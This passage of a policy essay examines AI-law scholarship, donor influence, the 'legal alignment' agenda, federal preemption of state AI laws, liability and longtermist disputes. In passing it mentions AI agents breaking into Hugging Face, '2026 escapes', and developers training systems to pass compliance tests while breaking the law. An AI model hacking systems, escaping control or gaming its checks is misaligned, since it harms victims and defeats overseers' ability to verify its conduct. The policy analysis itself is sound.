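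The study shows that a donor-backed programme of legal education can change what courts decide, but not that the programmes on AI risk have done so. Manne taught sitting judges, while the Legal Priorities Project's summer institute was mostly for newcomers. LawAI also chooses its fellows instead of taking whoever applies first, so if its former fellows favour strict AI laws, they may have favoured them before they arrived.

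A researcher could get round this by comparing people who only just won a fellowship with people who only just missed one. Suppose each group had 30 people, and five years later 15 of the fellows and 9 of the others had written in favour of licensing AI developers. The gap of 20 percentage points would be a rough estimate of the fellowship's effect, although with so few people it could easily be due to chance. Even a reliable result would leave open whether the fellows had given in to a donor's wishes or been persuaded by a good argument. The same doubt applies to Manne's judges, some of whom may have learned economics that improved their decisions.

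A closer test of the money's influence would look for cases where a donor's financial interests diverge from the donor's stated beliefs. Someone who fears AI and owns part of Anthropic has reason to want strict rules, but also reason to want rules that Anthropic can accept. LawAI publishes comments on bills, and Anthropic publishes its positions on many of the same ones. If LawAI regularly softened its advice where Anthropic objected, but not where other companies did, that would be evidence of influence. The comparison would be much more informative if LawAI disclosed which of its donors, if any, owned shares in an AI company.

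## Where the two sides agree

Some people from different sides of this dispute already write together. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on how to build AI systems that obey the law. Its seventeen authors include Cullen O'Keefe, LawAI's director of research, as well as Rishi Bommasani and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped write the Stanford critique of AI licensing. The other authors include the internet law scholar Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard, Peter Henderson of Princeton, who works on both law and computer science, and the philosophers Seth Lazar and Atoosa Kasirzadeh. The Survival and Flourishing Fund and Coefficient Giving were among the funders.

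None of these scholars is a declared opponent of LawAI, so while the paper is good evidence that technology-law scholars and philosophers will work with the funded lawyers, it is much weaker evidence that the harshest critics would.

### Software that obeys the law

Kolt and colleagues describe three "pathways" for using law to design an AI system. One is to make the system follow the rules that would bind a person doing the same job. For example, a coding agent building a website would check the licences on any text and pictures it found, and wouldn't copy protected work without permission.

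Another pathway is to use lawyers' methods of interpretation. Suppose a company has told its chatbot to "respect privacy", and a user asks it to work out who runs an anonymous social media account. The instruction alone doesn't determine whether the chatbot should help. The chatbot could compare the request with earlier cases and consider the purpose of the instruction, much as a judge would with a vague statute.

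The remaining pathway is to model an AI's duties on those in existing legal relationships. People who manage someone else's money must stay within their authority, avoid conflicts of interest and ask when their instructions are unclear. An AI assistant that makes payments for its user could have the same duties.

AI companies now mostly write their systems' principles themselves, with little public involvement. Legislatures and courts at least try to make law in public, and voters can change it. Kolt and colleagues therefore expect their approach to appeal to people with very different views of AI's future. A system that obeyed the law would refuse to make discriminatory decisions, help with fraud or hack other people's computers. The agents that broke into Hugging Face six months after the paper appeared would have failed this standard regardless of whether AI poses a risk of extinction.

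The authors call obedience to law a "lower bound", or minimum. Law doesn't address many moral questions, and a chatbot could break no law and still harm its users' long-term health. Legislators also wrote most laws with people in mind. An action that is harmless when one person does it may do a lot of damage when millions of fast AI agents do it at once.

Law works better as a lower bound on an AI system's conduct in ordinary cases than in extreme ones. Kolt and colleagues say that a well-designed system would refuse to carry out laws that support slavery or genocide, and a system that must sometimes break the law doesn't treat it strictly as a lower bound. They leave harder cases open, such as a tax law that mainly hurts a minority too weak to get it changed. A system that chose which laws to follow would also be dangerous.

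The authors also insist that designing AI to obey the law can't replace regulating companies. Such design doesn't compensate anyone when it fails, so they want developers or users to remain liable in some circumstances. Outsiders can't check a system properly without seeing its instructions and training data, which companies have little reason to reveal. A developer might train its system to pass the compliance tests while breaking the law in ways that are hard to detect. Possible remedies include compulsory disclosure, testing before and after release, and certification for high-risk uses. If the authors didn't insist on regulation, critics would have good reason to fear that companies would offer law-abiding software as a substitute for it.

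### The fight over state laws

Agreement on legislation is stronger evidence of common ground than agreement in a research survey, which doesn't commit anyone to supporting a bill. The clearest example is the campaign to protect state AI laws. Congress can override state law on many subjects, a power called preemption. In May 2025, a House committee approved a clause that would have barred states from enforcing almost any law aimed at AI for ten years.

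Groups from both sides signed a 2025 letter, *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws*. The campaign group Demand Progress sent it with more than 140 other organisations, according to the group's *Tech Workers, Teachers, Artists Oppose AI Preemption Measure*. The signatories included Encode AI, which had co-sponsored California's SB 1047, and the Distributed AI Research Institute, whose founder, Timnit Gebru, is among the best-known critics of longtermism. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and Georgetown Law's privacy centre also signed. The signatories listed harms ranging from unfair decisions on rents to cyberattacks and biological weapons, and admitted that they would "undoubtedly disagree with each other" about other parts of the legislative package.

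LawAI and CLAIR are not among the signatories, but one of LawAI's lawyers reached a similar conclusion separately. In *AI Federalism*, Bullock (2025) called the moratorium unprecedented because it would have displaced a very broad category of state law without replacing it. When Congress deregulated airlines in 1978, it barred states from regulating rates, routes and services, but they could still license pilots, control building around airports and decide who pays for damaged luggage. Bullock adds that nobody could sensibly have decided who should regulate airport noise a few years after the aeroplane was invented, because modern airports didn't exist.

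Bullock thinks frontier AI should ideally be mainly a federal matter. He would have Congress override narrow groups of state laws once it has decided how to regulate the same subject itself. He calls fears of state overregulation "currently speculative" and says the same of fears about existential risk. Few people would expect a LawAI researcher to say this about existential risk, though he wrote it before the 2026 escapes.

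Several critics of the industry also objected to the moratorium's breadth. *Expert Perspectives on 10-Year Moratorium on Enforcement of US State AI Laws* (Hendrix, 2025) collected comments from eight contributors, including the directors of the AI Now Institute and a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union. Matthew Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology pointed out that the clause might stop a school board from banning pupils from writing essays with chatbots. Mark Bartholomew, a law professor quoted in the University at Buffalo's *Proposed 10-year ban on state AI laws would repeat social media mistakes* (2025), compared the proposal with the failure to regulate social media in time. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

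Both sides are divided on how the states should use the power they kept. Jake Karr, who runs a technology law clinic at New York University, opposed the moratorium but told Hendrix that much recent state technology law was "rash and misguided". He prefers general laws on privacy, consumer protection and injury to laws that single out AI. That preference counts equally against SB 53 and Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination.

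Among the catastrophic-risk scholars, Kevin Frazier has argued for a federal override of state AI laws. The 2024 agenda he wrote with Arbel and others left open how power should be divided between Washington and the states. A year later, he and Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute wrote an article, cited in ARI's *AI Law Preemption Report* (2025), telling Congress to "get serious about preemption". Frazier is also a research affiliate of LawAI, so people connected with the institute disagree about this.

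### An executive order and a three-year override

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. Bullock (2025), in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, explains that a president acting alone generally can't cancel state laws. The order instead directs the Justice Department to challenge the laws in court and directs agencies to look for grants they can withhold from states that keep such laws.

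The main constitutional argument against state AI laws is that they burden trade between states. Bullock expects it to fail against the best-known laws. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court generally required proof that a state had discriminated against businesses elsewhere. He worries more about the threat to grants, because it could affect an estimated $21 billion or more in broadband money, which poorer states may be unable to give up. EPIC also argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, and has contested every federal attempt since that December, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). LawAI and EPIC reached their similar legal views separately.

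In an earlier draft of the order, which leaked in November, the White House criticised Colorado's discrimination law and California's SB 53 together. It dismissed catastrophic risk as a "purely speculative suspicion" and blamed the laws on people using fear to capture regulators. Critics of the existential framing have made both complaints, but the White House also used them against a discrimination law.

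The signed order still criticised Colorado's law but no longer mentioned SB 53, catastrophic risk or capture. Bullock called the change a minor win for people who worry about AI safety, but the change did nothing for a job applicant in Colorado rejected by biased software. The episode suggests that a future government could divide the coalition by sparing the laws one side cares about most.

Congress returned to the subject in June 2026 with the draft Great American AI Act, which would have overridden state AI laws for three years. A safety group complained that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). StateScoop's *Coalition of state lawmakers again urges Congress to reject AI preemption proposal* reported that state legislators wrote to oppose the override itself. Stronger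 federal safety rules might have satisfied the safety group but not the legislators. But Hashim and colleagues reported that, by December, none of the three leading federal proposals would have overridden stronger state laws.

A compromise is possible in principle. In *Attorney General Phil Weiser letter to Congress RE*, Colorado's attorney general defended the state's right to make its own rules but said the best federal framework would override state authority in most areas. Weiser wanted effective national standards first, with state attorneys general allowed to enforce them. Bullock takes a similar position but would probably keep the override narrower.

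### Liability, incident reports and whistleblowers

Kolt and colleagues' joint paper supports developer liability, but only in general terms. In it, O'Keefe, Lazar, Henderson and Zittrain all endorsed the principle that companies should sometimes pay for harm their systems cause, but not strict liability or Weil's punitive damages. Kaminski, who criticised risk regulation for giving victims too little, and Weil separately concluded that liability should play a larger role.

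The fight over state laws also affects liability, because most American tort law is state law. *AI at a Crossroads* (2025) is the record of a House Judiciary Committee hearing at which both Frazier and Hartzog's co-author Neil Richards testified. At the hearing, Representative Hank Johnson warned that a federal override could abolish ordinary injury claims along with state AI statutes. He cited *Riegel v. Medtronic*, in which the Supreme Court held that a federal ban on state "requirements" for medical devices also covered duties judges had developed through cases. Johnson said Congress would need to protect such claims explicitly. Without that protection, the override could defeat both Weil's proposal and a lawsuit by the parents of a child harmed by a chatbot.

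Agreement on incident reporting is broader. Kolt and colleagues propose reporting cases in which an AI system breaks the law and causes harm. LawAI's Mackenzie Arnold wants reporting to be mandatory, and Narayanan and Kapoor, who reject the case for extraordinary measures against AI, also support reporting rules. The proposals differ in scope, however. Bullock writes of reporting "frontier AI incidents", so a small credit-scoring program that discriminated against Black applicants would fall under Kolt and colleagues' proposal but probably not under his.

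The National Whistleblower Center and others (2025) sent congressional leaders a second joint letter on December 2, with the same title as the one from May, *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws*. The signatories include Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard professor who helped found the study of internet law; Stuart Russell, a computer scientist known for warning about uncontrollable AI; and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who forecasts rapid and dangerous progress. The letter brings together people from technology law and AI safety, but it doesn't include one of the dispute's main critics, because Lessig has represented OpenAI whistleblowers and isn't a critic of their fears.

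The signatories give examples of both kinds of concern. They discuss a sixteen-year-old who died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT, and mention biological weapons and loss of control. They praise SB 53 because it protects employees who report a catastrophic risk even when nobody has broken a law. A worker may notice the most dangerous practice before any legislator thinks to ban it.

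The signatories disagree with Bullock about overriding state laws in exchange for a federal one. He suggests that Congress could protect AI whistleblowers nationally and, in return, override only the state laws on the same subject. The signatories support a federal whistleblower bill, but they want it to set a minimum that adds to state law, and they reject any deal that trades it for the states' power to govern AI. Their main fear is a sweeping override, so some of them might accept a very narrow exchange. Even so, people who want the same protection could end up on opposite sides of a vote.

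### Shared measures and different reasons

Cass Sunstein calls this kind of cooperation an "incompletely theorized agreement". For example, people can pass a law to protect an endangered species without agreeing on why it matters. One may value the species for religious reasons and another for the medicines it might yield.

In 2021 Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas argued in *Bridging the gap* that people concerned with near-term and long-term problems in AI could cooperate on selected policies while keeping their separate reasons. Maas has since been on LawAI's paid staff. The letter of May 2025 is close to what they proposed, since its signatories needed to agree only that Congress should reject one clause. Such agreements work best when neither side has to give up much to support a measure. They give little guidance when a legislature has to choose between two measures, because that choice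 depends on the reasons everyone agreed to leave aside.

Kasirzadeh tries to bring the two sides' reasons closer together. Her paper *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent machine, with an "accumulative" one, in which manipulation, surveillance, insecure computer systems and economic disruption gradually weaken a society until it collapses permanently after a shock it would once have survived. On this account, a lawyer who fights surveillance would also be helping, in a small way, to reduce existential risk.

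This is a more ambitious attempt to bridge the two sides than Stix and Maas's, and it needs more evidence. Many societies have survived propaganda, unemployment and war without permanent collapse, so defenders of the account have to show why the harms from AI would add up to one. The account also doesn't say which of the smaller harms to tackle first. It does help explain why sharply separating present harms from catastrophic risk can be misleading, especially for damage to elections or public trust.

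In a 2023 *Science* editorial, *AI safety on whose terms?*, Lazar and Alondra Nelson accepted that AI could be dangerous but argued that technical fixes depend on the institutions and incentives around them. Nelson had led the White House office that produced the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*. They thought that no group of experts, and certainly not technologists alone, should decide which harms count and whose values AI should serve. Lazar's part in the legal alignment paper fits this argument well, since law gives the public at least some say in how AI systems behave.

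### Irreversible harm without longtermism

A critical legal scholar can also come to fear irreversible harm without relying on longtermism. Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, starts from the idea of organised irresponsibility, meaning arrangements that let powerful people do harm without answering for it. Many of these arrangements are legal. Until the 1990s, for instance, English law let a husband rape his wife with impunity, even though England prided itself on the rule of law.

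Veitch, who teaches at the University of Hong Kong, thinks AI companies begin by acting within the law or in its gaps. For example, they collect text and pictures from the internet to train their models, and a court can still decide whether that breaches copyright. But the trained systems increasingly act on their own, and Veitch argues that the categories of legal and illegal can then no longer be applied usefully to what they do. On this view, applying the law to software has no effect, because software isn't a legal person and can't be deterred by prison. Governments also come to depend on the technology and can't let it collapse, just as they couldn't let the banks collapse in 2008. Veitch expects large and irreversible harm for which nobody is accountable.

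The comparison with a horse is weaker than it looks, because although courts don't try to deter horses, they can make an owner pay when a horse injures someone. Weil would treat AI developers similarly. Veitch could reply that companies move between countries, and that some AI agents may soon run on decentralised networks beyond any government's reach. This is a serious problem for agents of that kind, but it didn't arise at Hugging Face, where investigators traced the attack to OpenAI.

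Veitch and the catastrophic-risk scholars fear similar outcomes but disagree about the remedy. Veitch thinks neither law nor democracy can restrain AI, partly because both protect private property from voters, and calls for new institutions without describing them. Kolt and colleagues would design AI systems to obey the law, so that compliance wouldn't depend on the threat of punishment. Veitch would probably answer that these systems would be obeying the same law that had allowed the harm.

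### What comes first

AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin-based group that investigates automated decisions, takes long-term risks seriously and accepts that future people matter. In its 2025 position paper, Müller and Spielkamp, in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, object to the way longtermists compare those risks with everything else. Suppose that 10^16 people could live in the future and AI has a 1% chance of preventing it. The expected loss is:

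10^16 × 1/100 = 10^14 lives

That is about 12,500 times the number of people now alive. No rights violation today, however serious, can outweigh such a figure. Müller and Spielkamp conclude that the two kinds of work could inform each other in theory, but that real dialogue is impossible while one side's method is built to override the other's concerns. They also argue that human rights abuses could weaken democracy until countries can no longer cooperate against existential threats. They consider this chain of events about as plausible as a disaster from misaligned AI. They suspect that people are biased against such complicated chains, but admit that this needs research.

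Müller and Spielkamp mainly criticize philosophers such as William MacAskill. Their objection to reasoning about the far future applies much less to the legal scholars, most of whose arguments don't depend on it. Dialogue with these scholars should therefore be easier than Müller and Spielkamp suggest. But even without appeals to enormous numbers of future people, the two sides would still disagree about priorities, because they disagree about how likely a catastrophe is.

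Under the joint research agenda, a team that tests whether AI systems obey the law still has to decide which laws to test first. It could begin with hacking and weapons offences, or with discrimination in hiring and lending. Kolt and colleagues don't rank these options.

### Who should control the technology

Both sides fear that AI will help people abuse power. Kolt and colleagues, for example, discuss groups that might use AI to stage a coup. A system that obeyed the law would refuse to help them, but it would work as usual for the founders Cohen describes, because their control of their companies is legal.

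Müller and Spielkamp want the public to decide what kinds of AI to have, who may develop them and within what limits. The AI Now Institute's directors told Hendrix that the state laws under attack were "just tinkering at the edges of the problem". Kolt and colleagues would require more disclosure and testing but leave most design decisions with the companies, and LawAI's proposals on reporting and whistleblowers would not change who owns the systems either. If these measures worked, they might prevent a catastrophe and still leave a handful of companies owning the systems everyone else had come to depend on. Many of the funded scholars would consider that a great improvement, even if some also wanted the companies' power reduced. Cohen and AlgorithmWatch would still think the wrong people were making the most important decision.
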